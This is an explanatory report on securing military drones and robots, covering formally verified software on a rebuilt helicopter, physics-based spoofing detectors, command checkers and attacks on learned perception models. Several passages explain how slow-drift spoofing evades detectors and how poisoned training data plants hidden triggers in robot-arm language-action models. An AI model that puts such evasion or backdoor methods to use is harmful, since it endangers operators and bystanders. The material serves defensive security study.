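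The engineers first moved the old mission software into a virtual machine on top of seL4. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, in which Linux can run as if it had the hardware to itself. This step added no security, because an attacker who got into the software could still take control of all of it. Boeing also had to replace the helicopter's old Pentium processor with an Intel Core i7, because the Pentium lacked the features that seL4 needs to run virtual machines.

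They then divided the software among several partitions, so that a crash or a break-in in one would leave the others running. The partitions still had to exchange some data, through channels that the engineers kept as narrow as they could. Smaller partitions improve isolation but slow communication and take more work.

In the third step, the engineers rewrote the critical parts to run directly on seL4, without Linux underneath. They used Ivory, a programming language from the company Galois that rules out common memory errors. For example, an Ivory program cannot read past the end of a list, because a position beyond the end wraps round to the beginning. This keeps the program within its memory but can make it use the wrong item, and Boeing's engineers found that it could cause errors, according to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the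 project's final report.

The engineers also added a component to check that messages came from an authenticated ground station, and another to control which station could steer the helicopter and which could only watch or operate the camera. A new geofence kept the aircraft inside a permitted area. The engineers left the camera software and the data-recorder software largely unchanged, each in its own Linux partition, partly because money was short and partly to show what isolation could do. Testers later launched attacks from these partitions.

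Finally, the engineers assessed the whole system by asking what an attacker who controlled each part could do. The network code was ordinary C and might well have contained flaws. But it handled only encrypted messages, so an attacker who controlled it could corrupt or insert traffic but not forge a valid command. The camera partition was the weakest part, and the engineers expected it to have vulnerabilities. An attacker there could send false data to the mission manager, so the mission manager checked the data before using it. Software tools also checked a model of the design and proved, for instance, that the modelled helicopter accepts a navigation command only from a sender with authority to navigate.

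### Checking what comes in

Isolation leaves open the channels that programs need for their work, and an attacker can send something harmful through them. Incoming data first goes through a parser, a routine that converts it into a form the program can use. If the parser is faulty, a malformed message may let the sender take over the program. DARPA links roughly 80 per cent of the software vulnerabilities in CVE, a large public catalogue, to parsing.

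HACMS therefore included verified parsers, and a later DARPA programme, SafeDocs, built tools for making them. Many data formats are loosely defined, so programs interpret them differently, and attackers exploit the differences. SafeDocs researchers wrote precise, machine-readable definitions of such formats and used them to generate checkers that reject malformed data. A good parser can protect a drone from badly formed commands, but it will still accept a harmful command that is well formed, such as one to fly into a hill.

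### The attacks on the rebuilt aircraft

DARPA gave the red team six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter. The team had all the code and documentation, which is more than most enemies would have, but it failed. It then received full administrative control of the camera partition, as if it had already broken into it, and still could not reach anything else.

On 9 February 2017 the team attacked the helicopter in flight near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. The red team had prepared a maintenance device that carried a virus and plugged into the data recorder's USB socket. With the old software, the virus could spread from the recorder and make the camera fold away, which would have ended the mission, but the new software confined it to the recorder's partition.

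Boeing staged the other attack, which imitated a supplier who had tampered with the camera software. In one flight mode the helicopter circles whatever point its camera is pointed at, and the altered software gave it a false point outside the permitted area. Isolation did not stop this, because the camera software had a legitimate reason to send that information. The geofence checked the helicopter's position and speed against the boundary and made it circle before it crossed. Until then the helicopter had acted on the false information, so the attack would presumably have worked if the false point had been inside the boundary.

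The engineers also flew a research quadcopter in April 2017, once with insecure software and once with the verified version. In both flights the attackers got into the camera's virtual machine over Wi-Fi. On the insecure drone they escaped from the virtual machine, replaced the encryption keys with their own and landed the drone in "hostile" territory. On the verified drone they could see only blank memory outside the virtual machine, so they overloaded it until it crashed. The drone lost its camera but kept its command link, and the operator restarted the camera software from the ground within seconds, which comes close to what NIST means by resilience.

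Cofer and colleagues report that, across the whole programme, the red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. Those parts made up all of the quadcopter's software and most of the helicopter's. In their final report, the testers called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", to a degree rarely seen even in hardened systems already in service. The tests were useful even for code with a proof, because they could have exposed a false assumption in that proof.

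### What the proofs left out

DARPA makes stronger claims than its testers did. It writes that proving what software does and does not do "implies someone cannot hack it", and that the testers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition. It also says that nobody has hacked the system since, and that attackers at the hacking conference DEF CON failed to hack the quadcopter.

The mathematical guarantee was incomplete for the helicopter. Its mission computer had an Intel processor, and Rockwell Collins acknowledged in 2017 that the proof for 64-bit Intel processors still had open assumptions in the step from the design to the C code. The seL4 team has since completed that step. But the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* still lists no integrity or confidentiality proof for Intel, and the existing Intel proof excludes the virtual-machine features the helicopter relied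 on. The red team's failure to escape is still good evidence that the partition worked.

The safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and fly by hand, and Rockwell Collins considered this enough to keep the flight safe whatever happened to the mission software. The risk to the two test pilots was therefore smaller than DARPA suggests when it cites its willingness to risk their lives as a sign of extreme confidence.

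The engineers stated other limits. They treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even a command to crash, because a military operator might have a reason to destroy a drone. If an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, Cofer and colleagues see no easy remedy. They also set jamming aside, because software cannot stop an enemy from transmitting, and required only that the aircraft carry out its planned response to a lost link. The Ukrainian unit that made Russian drones fly back and forth until they ran out of fuel exploited such a response.

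The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system that has not been formally verified, because its hardware required it. The innermost control loop was also still the old C code. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. This protects reasonably well against radio attacks but less well against someone who can open the aircraft and connect to the flight computer directly. The team's claims about seL4 also exclude attacks that exploit hardware faults.

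There were also gaps between the proven parts. The tool that assembled the final software was mostly unverified, and so was the compiler for Ivory. The drivers, which connect software to hardware devices, had no comparable guarantee, because a proof would need an accurate model of each device and manufacturers seldom supply one. Drivers also caused the team's worst delays. One fault that appeared only under heavy load took at least a person-month to find and fix, and was fixed only two weeks before a demonstration.

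No theorem covered the entire system of either aircraft. The seL4 developers describe the link between their proofs and whole-system security as informal, although they think a complete theorem is feasible. Even a complete theorem would not ensure that the aircraft's information was accurate, because verified code processes false sensor data the same way it processes correct data.

Some gaps have narrowed since then. In 2026 the company Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, a different family from the helicopter's Intel chip. According to its announcement, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, this completes the proof of isolation on those processors. Timing leaks are still a research problem, which *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026), presented to a workshop in July, discusses. The proofs also don't cover the hardware that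 stops a device, such as a network card, from writing directly into another program's memory.

### From one helicopter to the armed forces

Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, which suggested that other manufacturers could do the same. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. But *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, September 2025) still described the successes as small, scattered and largely unused by the armed forces.

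Their newest example is the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle that the Army secured in a DARPA test in 2024. The test was part of Assured Micropatching, a programme for repairing software whose source code no longer exists. This problem is common in old military equipment, though the Little Bird did not have it. Mills and colleagues report that even a hacker who had got into the vehicle could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. The result is impressive if it holds up, but they do not describe the attacks or say how long the testers had, and all three work for DARPA or advise its leadership.

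DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects that will test the method on equipment in service. The projects are jointly funded with each of the armed services, last about 24 months each, and will measure the resilience gained and the time, money and expertise needed. A pilot on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, began in 2025. A smaller scheme, the Accelerator, pays for 18-month projects in which a red team attacks a system before and after engineers apply the tools. That should give better evidence than a single success, because it measures both the change and the effort.

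The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants wider use of DARPA's formal methods, and directed the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving them into production. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026) presented the work so far on 11 May 2026, including a proposed ladder of five levels. A programme could start with the lighter levels and climb only as far as its needs and budget justify.

| Level | What the contractor would deliver | Informal aim |
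|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically | Accurate building plans |
| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface | Locks on all the doors |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety for each module and for the whole | No corrupted or leaked data |
| 4 | Models and proofs of stated properties | Models that matter to the mission |
| 5 | Specifications of correct function, with proofs of security against defined threats | Proven security against those threats |

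The rebuilt Little Bird's software was not all at the same level. Its Ivory code was roughly at level 3 and the checks on its ground-station protocol at level 4, while the old camera software would barely have reached the lowest level. This unevenness was deliberate, and a contract that demanded one level for a whole aircraft could waste effort on parts that isolation already contains.

The ladder is only a proposal, and Shull's slides mark the strategy as "pre-decisional". The evidence on costs is also limited. Shull counts more than 20 transfers of DARPA's tools to military acquisition programmes. A Pentagon assessment in 2025 found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but the slides give no figures for them. The Capstones are due to run until 2028.

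Mills and colleagues also cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90 per cent of the US military's cyber vulnerabilities. They do not explain how DARPA made the estimate, and nobody has yet applied the methods broadly enough to check it. Even if it is right, successful attacks might not fall by as much, because an attacker may need only one remaining vulnerability. Fewer software flaws also would not have helped in many of the incidents described earlier. The Predator's video was unencrypted by design, and jamming works even when software has no flaws. Isolation, however, might well have helped Unitree's robots.

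### Does AI remove the cost barrier?

Verifying seL4 took experts 20 person-years, which has discouraged many people from trying anything similar. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents evidence that this is changing. Anthropic, an AI company, and its partner Theorem had the AI model Claude write machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs use. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

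The proofs cover 239 small test programs that developers normally use to feed random data to the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that, in a model of Linux on RISC-V, an open processor design, each test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs do not cover library code that the test programs never reach.

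This is a large advance, but only at roughly level 3 of the ladder. It matters for robots because their mission computers use libraries to decode images and messages from outside, and attackers often get in through memory errors in such code. But a decoder that never crashes may still produce the wrong picture. The proofs also do not stop an attacker who gets in some other way from moving on to the next program, so a robot would still need something like seL4.

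AI has also made progress on the harder kind of proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. However, people had already decided what those theorems should state, and someone would have to do the same for a new robot before the system could prove anything about it.

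AI therefore removes much of the cost of writing proofs, but probably less of the cost of building a secure robot. On HACMS, getting drivers, old code and several sets of tools to work together took months, and proofs would not have shortened that work. In November 2014, Boeing began arranging approval for its first demonstration flight, which took place in July 2015. Shull lists a shortage of experts, difficult integration and missing policy among the barriers, but considers the belief that cost is prohibitive partly a misconception. The seL4 developers had already argued that systems like theirs could cost less than traditional testing, a claim the Capstones may now confirm or refute.

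AI also makes unproven code more dangerous. Version 17.0.0 of seL4, released in 2026, fixed security problems in code that the proofs do not cover. In *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of them. Attackers can use AI to search for the same kind of flaw, and most robots have far more unproven code than seL4 does. Leaving the Little Bird's drivers and flight-computer operating system without a proof was reasonable in 2017, but it is harder to justify now that finding flaws and writing proofs are both becoming easier.

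## How can a robot tell that its sensors or commands are false?

Verified software will still act on false sensor readings, and spoofed satellite signals are only one source of them. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a detection system for autonomous vehicles, lists experiments in which researchers disturbed gyroscopes with sound and cameras with lasers. To notice a false reading, the robot needs evidence that the attacker does not control, and the easiest such evidence to use is physics. For example, a position reading must be false if it puts a drone 50 metres from where it was hovering a second ago.

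### Predicting the next reading

A physics-based detector starts with a model of how the vehicle moves. Engineers usually know the form of the equations, which relate thrust, weight and inertia to motion, and they fit the unknown numbers to recorded flights. In flight, the detector takes the latest estimate of the drone's state and the commands just sent to the motors, and calculates what each sensor should report next. The residual is the difference between the report and the prediction:

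r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

Here y(k) is the reading at step k and ŷ(k) is the predicted reading. The simplest test raises an alarm when the size of the residual passes a threshold τ:

alarm if |r(k)| > τ

The threshold cannot be very small, because gusts, sensor noise and errors in the model all produce residuals without any attacker.

A threshold test treats each reading separately, so a modest error never triggers it, however long the error lasts. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

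S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b), with alarm if S(k) > h

The total starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance b at every step stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The total also cannot fall below zero, because a long quiet flight would otherwise make it so negative that it could hide a later attack.

The navigation software uses the residual for a second purpose, which is to correct its own estimate. In a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining predictions with noisy readings, the correction is:

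new estimate = prediction + K × r(k)

The gain K sets how strongly each reading affects the estimate. A false reading that passes the test therefore shifts the estimate slightly, and the next prediction starts from the shifted value.

### A hovering drone under attack

Suppose a hovering drone checks its satellite position once a second, with a gain of 0.2, typical noise of 2 m and a threshold alarm set at 6 m. If an attacker makes the reported position jump by 50 m, the residual is 50 m and the alarm sounds on the first false reading.

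A more patient attacker moves the reported position by 1 m every second. Without noise, the residual is 1 m after one second, 1.8 m after two and 2.4 m after three. It levels off at 5 m, because the filter then corrects its estimate by a fifth of that, or 1 m, every second, which matches the drift. Since 5 m is below the threshold, no alarm sounds. After a minute the estimate is about 56 m wrong, and the drone has moved about 56 m the other way.

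A cumulative-sum test with an allowance of 2 m and an alarm at 20 m catches this drift. The total begins to rise in the third second and passes 20 m in the thirteenth, when the drone is about 9 m out of place. But the test misses any drift slower than 0.4 m per second, because the residual then settles below the 2 m allowance and adds nothing to the total. At 0.3 m per second, the drone would be nearly 180 m out of place after ten minutes.

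If noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 m, it would push a 5 m residual past the 6 m threshold on roughly three readings in ten, so a careful attacker would have to make the readings drift more slowly to avoid detection. Noise alone would also exceed 6 m about once in 370 readings, causing a false alarm every six minutes. An engineer who finds that too frequent can raise the threshold, but this lets the attacker introduce a larger error without being detected.

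### How far an unnoticed attacker can push

Even a detector that an attacker can evade is worth having, because it limits the damage. While the cumulative-sum alarm stays silent, the residuals over t seconds can add up to at most h + b × t. Each residual moves the estimate by K times its size, so if the model is accurate, the hidden error cannot exceed:

K × (h + b × t) = 0.2 × (20 + 2t) = 4 + 0.4t metres

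That is 28 m after one minute, compared with 72 m under the threshold test alone. Both limits keep growing as long as the attack lasts.

An independent sensor can stop that growth. Suppose the drone also has a camera system whose position estimate is never more than 5 m wrong, and an alarm that sounds when the camera estimate and the main estimate differ by more than 10 m. The main estimate can then never be more than 15 m wrong without setting off the alarm. This works only if the software keeps the second sensor's readings separate from the first sensor's, which the Hornet Mini's software did not.

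*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) extends the comparison to motors and steering. Its method compares the positions implied by different sensors and infers from the robot's movement which commands the motors carried out. A mismatch between those commands and the ones sent suggests tampering with the motors. No such method works if an attacker can falsify everything at once, a case that Quinonez and colleagues explicitly exclude.

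Accelerometers and gyroscopes are useful as independent sensors because they need no outside signal. They are good at exposing a sudden jump, but small errors build up when software converts acceleration into position. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. They are therefore weakest against slow-drift attacks, which residual tests also handle worst.

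### What detectors caught in tests

In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) propose checking "control invariants", which are relations between commands and motion that should always hold for a given vehicle. They fitted a simple linear model to each of 11 combinations of vehicle and software, covering quadcopters, six-rotor drones and rovers. Data from about five flights gave reasonable accuracy, and the checks slowed the control software by less than 2.3 per cent. A model made for one vehicle predicted another's behaviour badly, so each type needs its own model.

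Their detector caught every attack, including false satellite-navigation positions fed to a rover, but most of the attacks were crude. In one series, even the mildest version replaced the drone's roll angle with a random value of up to 36 degrees either way. The researchers also lacked equipment such as sound emitters, so they imitated the attacks with code inserted into the vehicles' software.

Quinonez and colleagues replaced the linear model with one closer to the real physics of a quadcopter, and replaced the fixed time window that Choi and colleagues used with a cumulative sum. They found that the older method gave false alarms about 40 per cent of the time when its threshold was low enough to catch nearly all attacks. Choi and colleagues had reported no false alarms. The results probably differ because the two groups used different attacks and settings. Choi and colleagues chose the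 window and threshold separately for each vehicle, while Quinonez and colleagues used a three-second window throughout.

In a more telling test, they fed a simulated drone false altitude readings shaped to stay just below each detector's limit for 20 seconds. The drone crashed with the older detector, but with the new one it lost some height and recovered when the attack ended. Neither detector caught the attack, but the attacker had to keep the false readings small to stay below the new one's limit.

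In *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2020) attacked vehicles that used control invariants and a Kalman-filter detector. They pushed a drone more than 160 m off a 5 km route without triggering an alarm, and lengthened some rover missions by more than 65 per cent. Watching five to seven missions was usually enough to learn a detector's limits, although Choi and colleagues had expected attacks that imitate normal behaviour to be difficult. A designer should therefore not count on keeping those limits secret.

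But their attacker had considerable access, including the ability to read the program on board and replace some of its software libraries. Isolation of the kind used on the Little Bird would make that harder, but it would not stop someone who falsified the sensor's readings from outside.

A detector can also monitor a robot's network traffic instead of its motion. Researchers from Charles Sturt University and the University of South Australia tested this with the US Army Futures Command on the GVT-BOT (also written GVR-BOT), a replica of an Army ground combat vehicle. The robot's programs communicate through the Robot Operating System, a common framework with few security checks. In the test, a "man-in-the-middle" attacker, who intercepts and alters messages between two parties, overwrote the guidance data, and the robot stopped responding to its real operator.

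The researchers converted recorded traffic into images and trained a neural network to tell attacks from normal operation. Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* reports that the system stopped the attack 99 per cent of the time. This is a strong result, but the test used one slow vehicle and an attack the network had learned to recognise, so it is weak evidence that the system would stop unfamiliar attacks. The researchers still planned to try drones, whose motion is faster and more complex.

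| Test | Platform | Attack | Detected | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 11 drone and rover set-ups, using four real vehicles and simulators | False sensor readings, motor signals and control settings | All | None in 20 normal missions per vehicle | 0.2 seconds on average |
| Quinonez and colleagues | Small drone and model car, partly simulated | Constant errors added to sensor data | Nearly all | Below 2 per cent | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in two examples |
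| Dash and colleagues | Eight vehicles, three of them real | False data and delays kept below the alarm limit | None | Not applicable | Never detected |
| Mobility Engineering Technology | GVT-BOT ground robot | Man in the middle | 99 per cent | Below 2 per cent | Seconds |

The false-alarm figures are hard to compare because one is a count of alarms over whole missions and others are rates. A rate of 2 per cent could be tolerable if the detector makes one decision per mission, but if it makes one every second, the operator will get 72 false alarms an hour and probably switch the detector off.

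Wind is another problem. A simulated gust set off false alarms in the detector that Quinonez and colleagues built, because the autopilot was correcting for wind that the model did not include. Adding a wind sensor helped in the simulation, but it also gives an attacker another sensor to falsify. The team flew its real drone only when there was little wind.

### Attacks that hide in normal error

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly made attackers look stronger. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) reports that early studies had already shown that carefully structured false data could pass the residual tests of electric power systems. For drones, *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the same pattern as the hovering example, in which residual tests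 respond well to a sudden jump but miss a slow drift until the accumulated error is large.

*Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) found this weakness in PX4, which signals a problem when a test ratio exceeds 1. False positions kept the ratio below 1. In the simplest version of the attack, the cumulative sum became very large, so a better test on the same data would probably have caught the attack. A refined version kept the test ratio much lower.

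In two experiments in *Model-Free Budgeted Attack Scheduling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the alarm rates under attack were 1.08 and 0.69 per cent, which matched the normal false-alarm rates to four decimal places, so an operator who watched only the alarms would have had no reason to suspect an attack. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains mathematically why such attacks can do serious harm. If a system has a quantity that does not return to its old value on its own, the total error can grow arbitrarily large while the residuals look statistically normal at every step. Position is such a quantity, since nothing pulls a displaced drone back to where it was.

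These results describe what a capable attacker could achieve, but a less careful one may still be caught. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated drones running the ArduPilot autopilot while a spoofer shifted their satellite positions by 2 to 20 cm per second. The autopilot's own check never raised an alarm. A purpose-built monitor found the attack in all 20 runs at every speed when applied afterwards to the same residuals. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack, but ten runs are too few to establish the real rate. The simulated attacker applied a steady drift without shaping it to imitate noise, so the result does not contradict the theory. It suggests that autopilots make poor use of the residuals they already compute.

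One response is to estimate the risk that false readings could be hiding. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan, Kashima and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tracks another drone near a no-fly zone, using frequent readings that an attacker might falsify and occasional protected ones. Even when no alarm sounds, the monitor considers every false offset that is physically possible and consistent with the latest reading, and reports the highest resulting probability of intrusion. Under its assumptions, the chance that it understates the risk at any given moment stays below a level the designer chooses. The researchers tested it with a small Crazyflie drone in a room with motion-capture cameras.

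A drone could apply the same reasoning to its own position. In the hovering example, after a minute without an independent fix, it would allow for an error of up to 28 m in its estimated position and stay at least that far from a border or a friendly position. This wouldn't catch the attacker, but it would let the autopilot use the bound on hidden error.

The drone can also move in ways that expose a false sensor. In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) calculate the range of readings possible if the suspect sensors are uncompromised, and another range for each combination of sensors that might be compromised. The controller then adds small movements chosen to separate these ranges. Once the ranges no longer overlap, the readings can be used to rule out possibilities that don't fit. In a simulated drone, this exposed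 attacks on satellite navigation and on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The method needs some sensors that the attacker cannot reach, and the extra movements must be small enough not to disrupt the mission. Choi and colleagues suggested a similar method in 2018, using occasional test manoeuvres under control settings that the attacker does not know.

### Authenticated satellite signals

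Ideally, the receiver would reject a forged signal before it reached the navigation filter, which would be better than detecting it later. A forger without the keys cannot generate encrypted military signals from scratch, but managing the keys is as much of a burden here as it is for the Predator's video.

Civilian signals have long lacked such protection, but in July 2025 Europe's Galileo system began an operational service that authenticates the messages on its open signal. Each satellite sends a short code computed with a secret key, and reveals the key later. The receiver stores the message and code, then uses the key to check that they match. A forger cannot compute the right code before the key is released, and by then the receiver no longer accepts codes made with that key. The check takes tens of seconds, and a fast drone can fly a long way in that time.

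An attacker can falsify a receiver's position even when the signals are authenticated. The receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, and someone who records genuine signals and retransmits them with a delay can change those times without changing the message. Encryption does not automatically protect military signals from this attack. Authentication also does not prevent jamming. A drone that switches to unauthenticated signals when the protected ones disappear, as the RQ-170 is conjectured to have done, loses most of the benefit of authentication.

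A group of drones can also check where signals come from. Genuine signals come from satellites some 20,000 km away, while a spoofer is usually close enough that its distance from each drone differs noticeably. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) tests this in simulation. The statistical evidence weakened with the square of the transmitter's distance and grew with the fourth power of the swarm's size, so a 300 m swarm had about 123 times as much evidence as a 90 m swarm. The method would therefore help a small swarm little against a distant transmitter, and a single drone could not use it because it has no neighbour to compare with.

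### Navigation by camera

A drone can use a camera to find its position independently of satellite navigation. It compares the ground below with a stored map, as some Gerans do, or with landmarks whose positions it knows. Radio spoofing does not directly affect this method.

The protection is only as good as the camera's own accuracy over time. Park and Yoo derive the slowest satellite drift that a comparison with such a reference can detect:

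v* = 2γ / (1 − s)

Here γ is the fastest rate at which the reference may drift, and s is the fraction of the flight completed when the attack begins. The factor of 2 arises because the alarm must tolerate the reference's normal drift and because, in the worst case, the reference drifts in the same direction as the attack and hides part of it.

For an attack that starts a quarter of the way through the flight, the formula gives 2.67 × γ. The simulations gave 2.66 × γ plus about 1.3 cm per second for noise. If the camera position can drift by 1 cm per second, the attacker can pull the drone away at nearly 4 cm per second, or about 2.4 m a minute, without being noticed. In the hovering example, the cumulative-sum test alone allowed 24 m a minute. The formula assumes a steady drift, and an attack that began slowly and sped up took 5.7 times as long to detect.

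Position estimates from cameras can also fail in ways that an average error doesn't show. In Park and Yoo's simulations, the system tracked its position to about 6 cm while its landmarks were in view, within roughly 4 m, and then lost track of it. When references shared a fault, detection fell from 100 per cent to 17 per cent at a shared failure rate of only 10 per cent, so several cameras that use the same faulty map are not independent checks. Darkness, fog, snow and open water remove the features that a camera needs, and shelling can make a map out of date. An enemy may also be able to craft images that mislead the recognition software, which is a problem of learned-model security.

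### Commands that are genuine but harmful

Checking a command seems easier than checking a sensor, because cryptography can establish who sent the command. The sender attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the robot recomputes the code and checks that the two match before acting. If each message also carries a number that never repeats, the robot can reject an old command that an attacker has recorded and sent again. Proper authentication between the GVT-BOT's programs would probably have stopped the forged guidance data without a neural network to recognise it.

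Authentication verifies which key signed a command but not whether the command is sensible, so it cannot stop an attacker who controls the ground station. Physics-based detection does not help either, because a drone that obeys an order to fly into a hill moves as its model predicts. The residual, which is the difference between its predicted and measured motion, stays small until the drone crashes.

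The last option is to judge the command itself. Amorim and colleagues placed a checker called DATUM in front of the flight controller, with rules for which commands are acceptable in each state. They used seL4 to separate the checker and the controller from the network software, so that an attacker who breaks into a network driver cannot bypass the checker. They tested three kinds of harmful command.

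One was the early parachute release, which the checker blocks if the barometer shows that the drone is climbing. Another changed flight-control settings. PX4 checks that each setting is within its limits, but a combination of permitted values can still make the drone unstable, so DATUM uses a formula to check the settings together. The last involved a flight plan with more waypoints than the ground station had announced. This has happened by accident, when a pilot uploaded a plan again after an error and the drone later began to follow waypoints that the pilot thought it had discarded.

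DATUM detected all three. The researchers had written rules for these cases, so the result shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence about harmful commands that nobody foresaw. The added delay was small in simulation. With PX4, the average message delay rose from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds, and nearly all of the increase came from the isolation. The checker added about a quarter of a millisecond. The researchers have not yet measured the delay on a physical drone.

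Strict rules can also block a good pilot's commands. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a skilled operator who opens the parachute at a forbidden moment to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. Military operators have more reasons to break such rules, which is why the rebuilt Little Bird accepted even an order to crash. A designer could let a second person with a separate key override the checker, but that would take time and require a working radio link.

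Rules of this kind work best when the harm follows from the drone's own state, as with opening a parachute during a climb, and much less well when it depends on the purpose of the mission. An order to fly to valid coordinates at a safe height and speed will pass every check, even if they are those of an enemy airfield. A geofence can rule out some destinations in advance, as long as the compromised ground station has no authority to redraw it.

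## Can learned perception and control be secured?

A drone can determine its position exactly and accept only genuine commands, yet still mistake a painted sheet for a truck. Drones recognise objects using learned models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model gives the right answers for a large collection of examples. Engineers write the code that applies the weights to a picture, but the rule for recognising a truck comes from training.

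Formal verification therefore helps less here than it did on the Little Bird. A model can fail even if the software around it has no bugs. A proof can show that the code applies the weights correctly and never crashes, but it can't show that the model recognises trucks, because nobody can specify how a truck looks from every angle, in every light and under every kind of camouflage net.

### Why a tiny change can fool a model

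Consider a very simple model that multiplies each number in a picture by a weight, adds up the results and reports a truck if the total is high enough. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose they run from 0 to 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each number by only 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. If the attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers the others, the total rises by:

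150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by about 0.015, because most of the changes would cancel out. The deliberate change has nearly 400 times that effect, yet a person would see no difference in the picture. Tests with ordinary variation are therefore very unlikely to find it. Real models are much more complicated, but this build-up of small changes is one common explanation of why they are vulnerable too.

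Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, a comparison of attacks on robot models, define such an attack as:

x̂ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the largest change allowed. The subscript p determines how to measure the size of the change. If p is infinity, as in the example, the size is the largest change to any single number. If p is 2, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

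### Poisoned data, hidden triggers and stolen models

An attacker can alter a robot's inputs while it works without access to its computers, but one who can reach the training data may do more lasting damage. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals, gives the example of someone who alters stored training data so that a model fails in one kind of environment but still performs well on test ranges. If an army retrains its models on pictures from the front, an enemy may be able to corrupt the training data without breaking into the store, by staging some of the scenes in those pictures.

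A model with a backdoor works normally until a signal chosen by the attacker appears in its input. An attacker could create the backdoor by poisoning the training data, for example, or a dishonest supplier could train it in directly. The buyer's tests will probably miss it, because they would include the right signal only by luck.

Li and colleagues altered 4 per cent of the training demonstrations to build such triggers into models that control robot arms. Each altered demonstration paired a particular object and word with the movements the attacker wanted. When both were present, a physical Franka arm carried out the attacker's whole sequence in 50 per cent of trials. In simulation, three models did so in an average of 75, 52 and 48 per cent of trials. Triggers that only had to spoil the task or open the gripper had an average success rate above 90 per cent in nearly every simulated test.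 The Texas team found a similar difference with false navigation signals, which could crash a drone much more easily than steer it.

An attacker may also copy the model from a captured robot and test thousands of patterns on the copy in a laboratory, without risking discovery. A pattern that works should also work on every other robot with the same model. Russia reportedly did not get the Hornet's software, but designers can't assume that other attempts will fail.

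*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) suggests how much stolen weights would help an attacker. The researchers attacked OpenVLA, a freely available model for robot arms, with patches, which are printed patterns meant to mislead a model. When they had full access to the model, the arm failed in every run. Without access, it failed in 79.3 per cent of runs with physical patches. The arm failed in 39.5 per cent of runs with a harmless patch, so the attack itself added about 40 percentage points without the weights and 60 with them.

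Encrypting the weights makes them harder to steal, but someone with a working captured drone can still show it many images, record its outputs and train a substitute that behaves much the same way.

### From altered pixels to printed objects

To change individual pixels, an attacker needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. Without that access, the attacker has to put something in front of the camera, and its appearance changes as the robot moves. A pattern that covers 100 by 100 pixels from 50 metres away covers only 25 by 25 from 200 metres, which is about 94 per cent fewer pixels. Glare, rain and a slanted view can degrade it further.

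The attacker can prepare for this by designing the pattern for many views at once:

s* = the pattern s that gives the largest average of L(f(t(x, s)), y) over all views t

In this formula, t places the pattern in scene x at a given distance, angle and brightness, f is the model, y is the right answer, and L measures how wrong the model is. A pattern designed this way is usually weaker in any one view than a pattern made for that view alone.

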